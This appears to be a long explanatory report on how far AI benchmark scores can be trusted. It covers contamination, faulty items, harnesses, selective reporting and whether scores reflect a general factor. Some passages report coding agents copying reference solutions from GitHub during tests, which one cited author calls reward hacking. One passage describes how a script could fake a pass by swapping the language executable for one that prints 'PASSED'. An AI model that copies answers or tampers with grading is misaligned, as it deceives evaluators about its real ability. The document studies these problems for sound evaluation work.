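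*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination can raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 ordinary examples, and it averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks. They trained another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of every test item, and it averaged 53.3 per cent. The contaminated model scored about 11 points higher but was still far from perfect, so a model does not always memorise the test items it is trained on. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test items, averaged 61.2 per cent, higher than either.

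Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has seen the test before. They can check whether the test's wording is unusually predictable to the model, or give it half a question and see whether it supplies the rest. Neither sign is conclusive, since a good model can often guess how a sentence ends. The evidence is stronger when a model produces details that nobody gave it. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark built from real bugs in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each item for up to 15 turns. Given only one item's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the task and the exact fix, including line numbers.

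Researchers can also write a fresh copy of a benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little. To see what such a drop measures, suppose a model has memorised a share c of the items and gets a share p of the others right by its own ability:

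score = c + (1 − c) × p

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of the questions on an old test and correctly answers 70 per cent of questions it hasn't seen. It scores 76 per cent on the old test and 70 per cent on a fresh one. If the two tests are equally hard, the six-point drop is the effect of memorisation.

Contamination is still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the test's next questions and their answers, in order, and reproduced the original's misspelling of "example". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and the reference answer word for word. When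 they marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so contamination on this scale is not inevitable.

The 16.6-point fall is an upper limit on what the detected leaks added, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked items by itself. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how ERNIE did on the items it did not recite.

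| Benchmark | Items recited | Reported score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE correctly answered about 92 per cent of the items it could recite word for word and 86 per cent of the rest. If the 86 per cent reflects its real ability, the leak added about five points to its score. The true effect could be larger, because ERNIE may also have trained on items it didn't recite, and only a test on new problems could settle this.

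*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated a study of agents that seem to have information about a test's hidden grading rules. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned a rule missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. In one task, it had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, which weakens this example. Schaeffer and Räuker, who ran the original study, found stronger evidence when they changed a task to contradict a hidden rule and the Kimi model they tested still followed that rule.

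The best remedy is to test on items that people wrote after the model's training ended, and to keep those items private.

### Training aimed at a benchmark

A developer can raise a model's score without using any test items by training it on similar tasks or on the answer format that the benchmark rewards. Testers can look for this by altering the tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions under the same harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

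Part of these 13- and 16-point drops may occur only because the new tasks are harder, as with other altered problems. The rest could come from targeted training or contamination, which are hard to tell apart without the training data.

Targeted training can also produce a real but narrow skill, as practice on ARC-style puzzles may have done. The higher score then accurately reflects skill at those puzzles but shouldn't be read as a gain in general reasoning. New puzzles of the same type won't reveal how narrow the skill is, because the model can solve those too. Testers need different types of task that require the same ability to check for convergent validity.

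### Answers copied during the test

Agents with internet access can sometimes find the answers while taking the test. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks from real software projects. The tasks are changes that the projects' programmers have already made, so the solutions are online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the benchmark's maintainers blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

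The model could therefore solve about two-thirds of the copied tasks by itself. Copying the other 114 had added almost 16 points to its score. Some results change whenever an agent repeats a test, but chance probably explains little of this gain. In a similar experiment that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking access turned 186 passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

This error can distort a trend as well as a single score, because more capable agents seem better at finding answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compared Claude models with and without access. The newest model lost many points without it, while an older one lost almost none. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a competing coding model, but that model lost even more points.

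Dan and colleagues now cut off all network access except the connection to the model. They also grade each solution on a clean copy of the software, because an agent could otherwise tamper with the grading. They showed that, under the old system, a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the programming language's executable with one that printed "PASSED".

### Faulty items

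Each item in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a description of a bug, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI built the 500-item set in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems. In 2026 it audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those audited. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't mention that name, so a correct fix under any other name failed. Another problem's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

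The faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the set, so a model without prior knowledge of the solutions could hardly score above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning the software version that introduced the required setting. A model that remembers the original fix can solve an unfair problem that a model working only from the description is likely to fail, so a rise near the top of a benchmark may come mostly from memory.

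OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. By then the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1 per cent broken. Even by the lower figure, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound, so the model that scored 80.3 must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 points. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, reproduced a memorised fix or passed a test too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

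Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. For more than 200 tasks they changed only the grading files, so these counts do not mean that two-thirds of the old results were wrong. When they rewrote a task's instructions, they asked an engineer who had not seen the original or the reference solution to attempt it, and kept the new version only if that engineer's code passed the tests. This seems the best remedy for faulty items, although it is expensive. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the repaired set. But the repairs cannot undo contamination, because the solutions were public before developers trained the models.

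Problems written by specialists also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong, so scores before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

### Harness and computation

The largest measured effect of a harness comes from GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions. ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize also varied reasoning effort,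 a setting for how much computation the model uses before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, switching harnesses changed the score by 36 points. Extra computation affected the score a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other, perhaps because a model that forgets its reasoning has to work out the game again before each move.

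People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the Provider Adapter gives the model a similar advantage, so the 99.9 per cent shouldn't be dismissed as a trick. But each score depends on both the model and its harness, so comparisons between models should hold the harness constant. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives each the same help.

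Many reports did not compare the models in the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that ran in the Standard harness. That is a rise of 92 points, but with both models in the Standard harness the rise is 55 points, which is still very large.

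The harness matters much less on other tests. Dan and colleagues ran three models on their repaired coding tasks in three harnesses each. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. These harnesses differed mainly in the tools they offered, which handicaps a model less than erasing its reasoning in the middle of a long game.

### What developers choose to report

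OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The figure is genuine, but developers can usually choose among several genuine figures and have an obvious reason to report the highest.

Reporting only the best of several results raises a score even when all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model with the same ability, and chance moves each score by about two points (one standard deviation). The best of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a study by Singh and colleagues that found this kind of selective reporting had distorted comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena, the human-preference leaderboard since renamed LMArena.

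The simplest remedy for selective reporting is for outsiders to run the tests and publish every result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence against selective reporting in that case, but an outside test that uses the same broken tasks will produce the same errors.

### Ability that a test hides

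Under-elicitation means a test fails to bring out what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a clear case. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra with similar settings support it.

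Poor prompts can do the same harm, as Codex's 17-point gain on BIG-bench Hard from a better prompt showed.

Refusals also lower scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on making 32 programs run faster. On three of them, the provider's safety filters flagged cybersecurity or biology content and stopped Claude Opus 5.5. The model scored 65.6 per cent on the other 29, or about 59.5 per cent if the three count as zero. The higher figure is the better estimate of the model's ability, while the lower one is more useful to a customer, who needs a faster program regardless of why the model stopped. Even the higher figure may be too generous, since the three missing tasks may have been harder than the rest.

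Faulty test items can make models seem much less able than they are. Dan and colleagues examined 27 coding tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every model had failed the same 18 tasks before the repair, and afterwards all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. One task required the name "Sample" for an application whose name could not be read, but the instructions didn't say to remove ".app" from the file name. Once the instructions included this step, all five systems solved the task.

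A failure is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success. A model that solves a new, private problem without outside help has the ability to do so at least sometimes, but a model may fail because of a flaw in the prompt, the harness or the problem. Under-elicitation can also exaggerate progress. If testers test an old model under poor conditions and its successor under better ones, some of the apparent gain is ability the old model already had.

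### Splitting a 20-point rise

In an invented example, an earlier model scores 60 per cent on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks and a later one scores 80 per cent. Testers remove the possible errors one at a time, keeping each correction as they make the next.

| Test conditions | Earlier model | Later model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Average of ten runs instead of the best run | 60 | 79 | 19 |
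| Same harness for both models | 64 | 79 | 15 |
| No internet access | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Faulty tasks repaired | 70 | 84 | 14 |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind | 68 | 77 | 9 |

The choice of run accounts for 1 point of the rise, the harness for 4, copied answers for 3, and familiarity with the old tasks for 5. Repairing the faulty tasks adds back 2 points of difference that they had hidden. After these adjustments, the estimated true gain on this kind of task is 9 points.

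Outsiders can measure the effects of the harness, the internet and the choice of run if the earlier model is still available to test. They can find faulty tasks through an audit. They can measure the 5 points from familiarity, but they cannot divide those points between contamination and targeted training without seeing the training data. If targeted training gave the later model a narrow skill that also works on fresh tasks, some of the 9 points come from that skill, and only testing on different kinds of task would show how many.

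The split also depends on the order of the corrections, because the causes interact. On ARC-AGI-3, changing Astra's harness raised its score by 80 points at low reasoning effort and 36 at maximum effort, so testers would credit the harness with a different amount if they corrected for effort first. With only 500 tasks, the final 9 points could be off by up to five or six in either direction by chance, and the parts of the split that account for only one or two points could easily be noise.

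## Do scores on different tests reflect one general ability?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others too, and a single general ability might explain this correlation. But a developer can also improve a model on one kind of task without improving it on any other.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. People's scores on tests of different mental abilities correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

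### From correlations to a general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared language models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The 2024 journal version reports results for 591 models. Three of its tests illustrate how researchers derive a factor from correlations. GSM8K consists of school word problems, "Mathematical knowledge" combines questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics, and the third test covers European history.

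| | GSM8K | Mathematical knowledge | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |

Put each test in standard units, so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and add up each model's three scores. The variance of these totals is the sum of the nine numbers in the table:

3 + 2 × (0.80 + 0.68 + 0.80) = 7.56

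If the three tests were perfectly correlated, the variance of their total would be 9. It is 7.56, so the plain total captures 84 per cent (7.56 ÷ 9) of the variance in the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weights that capture the most variance. Here it gives mathematical knowledge about 5 per cent more weight than the other two tests, which barely changes the result. This weighted total is the first principal component, and the method then finds further components in the remaining variance. The variances of the three components, called eigenvalues, are 2.52, 0.32 and 0.16. They add up to 3 because each standardised test has a variance of 1.

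For K tests with an average correlation of r, the plain total captures

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

and the first component captures at least as much. Three unrelated tests would give a share of 33 per cent and ten would give 10 per cent, so a large share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

Factor analysis starts from an equation for how the scores arise:

score on test i = aᵢ × g + sᵢ

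Here g is a language model's level on a general factor, aᵢ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on g), and sᵢ is everything specific to that test. If the tests are correlated only through g, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.82, 0.97 and 0.82 reproduce the correlations in the table. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that g explains, and this share averages 77 per cent across the tests. The first component captured 84 per cent of the variance in the same data because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

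Three tests can't show that a general factor exists, because a single factor with three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit them.

The result also depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose three narrow systems each score 90 on their own test and 0 on the other two. Every pair of tests then correlates at −0.5, so there is no positive manifold. A positive manifold among language models is some evidence that they differ in kind from systems like Watson, but it doesn't show that they perform well, since a group of weak models can have one too.

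### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, many from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in scores, and they interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

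Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). This is hard to explain with a single ability, because the training should then have moved both scores in the same direction.

However, the sample was small and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where the usual minimum is 0.90. A second method that works better with small samples produced much the same groups of tasks. But two versions of one OpenAI model account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the published reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor mostly separates those two from the other 27 models.

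Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected four factors below a general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but that structure didn't fit. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance and a weaker one for reading and knowledge combined. Even this version fitted acceptably only after they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

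The 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, far above the human figure. One reason is that some tests have thousands of items, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. But the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a human intelligence battery. All used text, and nine of the 12 came from the exam collection MMLU.

In the same data, these tests do little to separate one ability from another. GSM8K, a school mathematics test, correlates at 0.68 with European history and at only 0.62 with each of two sets of elementary mathematics questions. The mathematics sets are short and therefore noisier, and correcting for noise raises their correlations to about 0.67 and 0.72 and the history correlation to 0.70. GSM8K is thus about as closely related to the history exam as to other school mathematics. In this sample, a high GSM8K score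 is mostly a sign of a generally better model and only weak evidence of a specific talent for mathematics.

Results for more recent models are similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

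They also tested ten models on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker picks the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. Psychologists regard this as one of the best measures of reasoning about new problems. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This suggests that a factor drawn from popular benchmarks may not extend to other kinds of tests. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the two may still be related. Scores on the picture version correlated strongly, at 0.87, with scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although only six models had both scores.

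The highest figure is from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, where the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of the possible scores are missing, and only 19 models have scores on all five of his core tests: MMLU, GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, the science exam GPQA Diamond and the competition problems in MATH.

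The first component's share depends heavily on the selection of tests and models. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete scores, and the share fell to 62 per cent. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04. Because both the tests and the models changed, it isn't clear which caused the drop.

The share formula makes the four studies roughly comparable. For Burnell and colleagues and for Ilić and Gignac, the last column shows the share calculated from their average correlations. For Haznitrama and colleagues, it shows their factor's share, and the first component's share should be at least as large. For Krakauer, it shows the published figure.

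| Study | Models | Tests | Published result | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together | At least 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% | At least 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% | At least 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% | 90% |

People's scores on 12 tests would give a share of about 50 to 54 per cent. The data in the three-factor study also contain a large general component, so it conflicts with the other studies less than it seems. Burnell and colleagues used a method that lets factors correlate, and it divides what all the tasks have in common among the three factors. Whether to report one factor or three is partly a choice about how to describe the same correlations.

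### A summary or a cause

A factor summarizes correlations, but the calculation doesn't reveal what produced them. Spearman thought his general factor reflected something real in the mind, a kind of energy that every task draws on. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without such an energy.

Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, and each test uses a random 600 of them. Two tests will share about 360 elements. If every element counts equally, the tests correlate at 360 ÷ 600, or 0.6. All the tests then correlate positively and a strong general factor appears, even though any element common to all of them is there only by chance. Other theories also explain the correlations without a common cause. In one, separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a better vocabulary makes it easier to learn history.

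Thomson's explanation suits language models well. Every text benchmark requires a model to understand English, follow the question and answer in the expected form. Larger models have usually trained on more text about law, history and programming, so their scores in all three subjects can rise together even if the knowledge in each is separate. If Thomson is right, an average correlation of 0.73 would mean a typical benchmark uses about 73 per cent of the available elements. That seems plausible for a dozen tests of reading and school knowledge.

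A single mechanism could also explain the correlations. Nearly all these models share the same basic design and are trained to predict text, so a general improvement in how a network learns from text might raise every score. The correlations alone aren't enough to choose between these explanations. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful, and the effect of instruction training on reasoning and language modelling suggests that these abilities are at least partly separate.

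Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects how well a model handles something new (intelligence) or what it has learned (achievement). They note that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a way to test this after Watson's *Jeopardy!* win in 2011. Experts would write a new set of IQ tests, and in the harder version, programmers could not add data or methods after learning what the tests contained. None of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study comes close to this, because all were public.

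Spearman's theory and Thomson's both imply that a model's general score should predict its result on a new benchmark fairly well if the benchmark resembles the old ones. The theories differ on unfamiliar tasks, where Thomson's implies that a high general score predicts good results only to the extent that the tasks use the same elements as the old benchmarks.

### When every model improves with time

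Factor analysis treats the models as separate test-takers, like people drawn from a population, but each company builds on its earlier models, and newer models tend to be better at everything. This alone can produce a general factor in their scores.

This example uses five invented models, released one a year. On every test, the trend rises by 10 points a year, from 30 to 70. The numbers in brackets show how far each score is from the trend.

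| Year | History | Programming | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (+4) | 27 (−3) | 31 (+1) |
| 2 | 38 (−2) | 46 (+6) | 36 (−4) |
| 3 | 46 (−4) | 50 (0) | 56 (+6) |
| 4 | 58 (−2) | 54 (−6) | 56 (−4) |
| 5 | 74 (+4) | 73 (+3) | 71 (+1) |

The three pairs of tests correlate at 0.93, 0.94 and 0.93, and the first component accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. The "general factor" in this example reflects only that scores on all the tests rise over time. The numbers in brackets are completely uncorrelated, so knowing that a model is unusually good at history for its year doesn't help predict how good it is at programming for its year.

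Psychologists have the same problem when they test children. In a group aged 5 to 15, nearly all measurements correlate with one another, even shoe size and vocabulary, because they increase with age. Intelligence tests therefore compare each child with others of the same age.

Krakauer made a similar correction by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. Release date explained 47 per cent of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the lowest figure, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the highest. After the correction, all ten pairs of tests still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Models that scored above the trend on one test tended to do so on the others, unlike the models in the invented example.

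Ilić and Gignac's data support this, because time can explain little of their result. In the larger sample from which they drew the 591 models, the middle half by date were added to the website within about 100 days of each other. The models varied much more in size, the number of adjustable values in the network, and size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

In his study of construct validity, Kearns argues that this kind of factor largely reflects model size. The figures from the 591 models don't support a claim that strong. A test with an average loading of 0.81 should correlate with size at about 0.54 × 0.81, or 0.44. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, holding size constant would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. The true relation is curved, which would lower the correlation slightly further, but most of it would remain.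 Size is a rough measure, though, and total training computation might explain more.

Kearns used a much larger sample of 4,395 models, with scores on 19 kinds of task from the reasoning benchmark BIG-bench Hard. His "structured capabilities model" links size to scores in two steps:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

An ordinary factor analysis has only the lower equation, so the effect of size may appear as an ability. The upper equation lets size influence several capabilities by different amounts (w), and the remainder is what a language model has beyond the level expected for its size. Before fitting the two-equation model, Kearns transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for levelling off near the top. He reports that it fits the scores better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for its complexity, and that the dominant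 factor disappears. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method based on principal components.

This weakens the case for treating the dominant factor as an ability separate from size. Larger models may still have a general ability that comes from their size. Controlling for size would then hide that ability, just as comparing children of the same age hides how much they learn between 5 and 15. Comparing 2026 models with 2020 models is meant to measure this kind of growth. The rise in scores over time is misleading as evidence of a common cause, but it is still evidence of broad improvement.

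Large samples can be less informative than they look. The 4,395 models came from a leaderboard that covered only 64 network designs, and many of its entries are modified copies of others. Companies may also release only models that did well in internal tests. Statistical formulas that assume independent test-takers will therefore overstate how certain a result is.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

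Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around 2023 and has since declined as companies took different approaches to building models. He divided the models into four periods and analysed scores on four tests in each (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval). The first component's share of the variance fell to 64 per cent in the last period, which began in September 2024 and included only four models.

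The published table also contains an error. The eigenvalues for four standardised tests must add up to 4. For the last period, the second eigenvalue is 1.88 and the first is 1.8 times as large, or about 3.4, so these two alone total about 5.3. The likely cause is that the paper's formulas appear to divide by the number of models, n, when standardising the scores but by n − 1 when calculating the correlations. This would make every eigenvalue too large by a factor of n ÷ (n − 1). With four models, the total would be 4 × 4 ÷ 3, or 5.33, which matches the sum above.

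| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Two checks support the correction. The corrected values for the middle periods, 0.24 and 0.42, match those in the paper's appendix. With three models, the data for the earliest period can yield only two components, so their eigenvalues must add up to 4, and the corrected ones total 3.99.

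The 64 per cent is unaffected, because the error enlarges the first eigenvalue and the total by the same factor. But correcting it weakens the case for a second factor. A common rule keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1. The paper notes that the second component meets this rule in two periods, but after the correction it does so only in the last one.

The first component's 64 per cent share of the variance is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. By a rough calculation, four unrelated tests taken by four models would give a share of about 60 per cent on average, because scores from so few models often correlate by chance. Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive and says that there are too few data to confirm it.

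The decline between the two middle periods has better support. On the five core tests, with seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes this to specialisation, and says time trends cannot explain it because there is almost no trend within six months. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and MATH scores were rising by about 34 points a year, so the trend probably accounts for part of the 92 per cent.

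Models may also have become more alike in overall ability. Suppose general ability varies between models by 15 points (one standard deviation), and each test adds its own independent variation of 5 points. Any two tests then correlate at 15² ÷ (15² + 5²), or 0.90, and with five tests the first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance. If the spread in general ability narrows to 8 points and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.72 and the first component's share to 78 per cent. This closely matches the reported decline, without any specialisation. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and scores near the top of a test have less room to differ.

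Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that seven of the ten correlations turn negative once he removes the first component, and the average correlation is −0.24. He takes this to mean that models trade ability in one area for ability in another, for example programming for knowledge.

However, subtracting each model's average score produces negative correlations by itself. With only two tests, a model that scores above its average on one must score equally far below it on the other, so the differences from the average correlate at −1. With five equally weighted tests whose differences vary by the same amount, the average correlation must be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, so the reported −0.24 is not evidence of a trade-off. The correlations that remain positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that harder reasoning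 and routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills.

### More than one number

If models differ in several ways, two numbers may describe them better than one general score. Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, found a second dimension in its benchmark data in 2025. Models at one end were better at long tasks with tools than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics and understanding images. Anthropic's Claude models stood out at that end, so Epoch called the dimension "Claudiness". It may reflect Anthropic's training priorities more than a basic division between abilities, and it could disappear if those priorities changed.

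Both of Epoch's dimensions still come from differences between models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) starts from the test items instead. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what an item demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or keeping track of other people's beliefs. GPT-4o rated each item from 0 upwards on every scale, following written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then measured how a model's success rate changed as the demand on one scale increased. A model's ability on that scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.

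In a hypothetical test, half the items need level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, and the other half need the reverse.

| | Knowledge ability | Reasoning ability | Knowledge-heavy items | Reasoning-heavy items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 3 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The two models have the same total, but their profiles predict that A will do much better on a quiz and B on a logic exam. The profiles also explain why, which a general factor doesn't.

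A profile doesn't depend on correlations within a group, so testers could make one for a single system such as Watson. Factor analysis can't place Watson on the same scale as language models because Watson has scores on only one kind of test. If testers rated each clue for the knowledge it requires, they could find the level at which Watson began to fail and compare it with a language model's. On most of the other scales, Watson would have had no measurable ability.

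One weakness of this method is that the profiles depend on someone's choice of 18 scales. A language model's ratings may also be wrong, particularly for items that are hard in ways it doesn't detect. Contamination distorts the results too, because a tested model that has memorised a difficult item appears able to solve it.

Profiles do not rule out a general factor either. Abilities on the 18 scales can correlate across models just as test scores do, and the cause of those correlations would be equally uncertain. But a new model that reached a higher level than an older one on every scale would be a broad improvement, whether or not the abilities had a common cause.

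## How are many tests combined into one scale of progress?

Measuring progress over several years requires a test that can distinguish among early models and among later ones, and no single benchmark does this for long. Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its records for three mathematics benchmarks show the problem. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong American high-school students, and FrontierMath contains research-level problems. A dash means the records contain no score.

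| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-4 score 81 points apart on GSM8K, but models better than GPT-4 can gain at most 8 more points. FrontierMath has the opposite problem, since GPT-4 and the far weaker GPT-2 would both score about zero. Comparing models across a wide range of ability therefore requires several benchmarks, and combining them requires an estimate of how much harder one is than another.

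### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It borrows from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Examiners developed IRT to compare students who had taken different tests.

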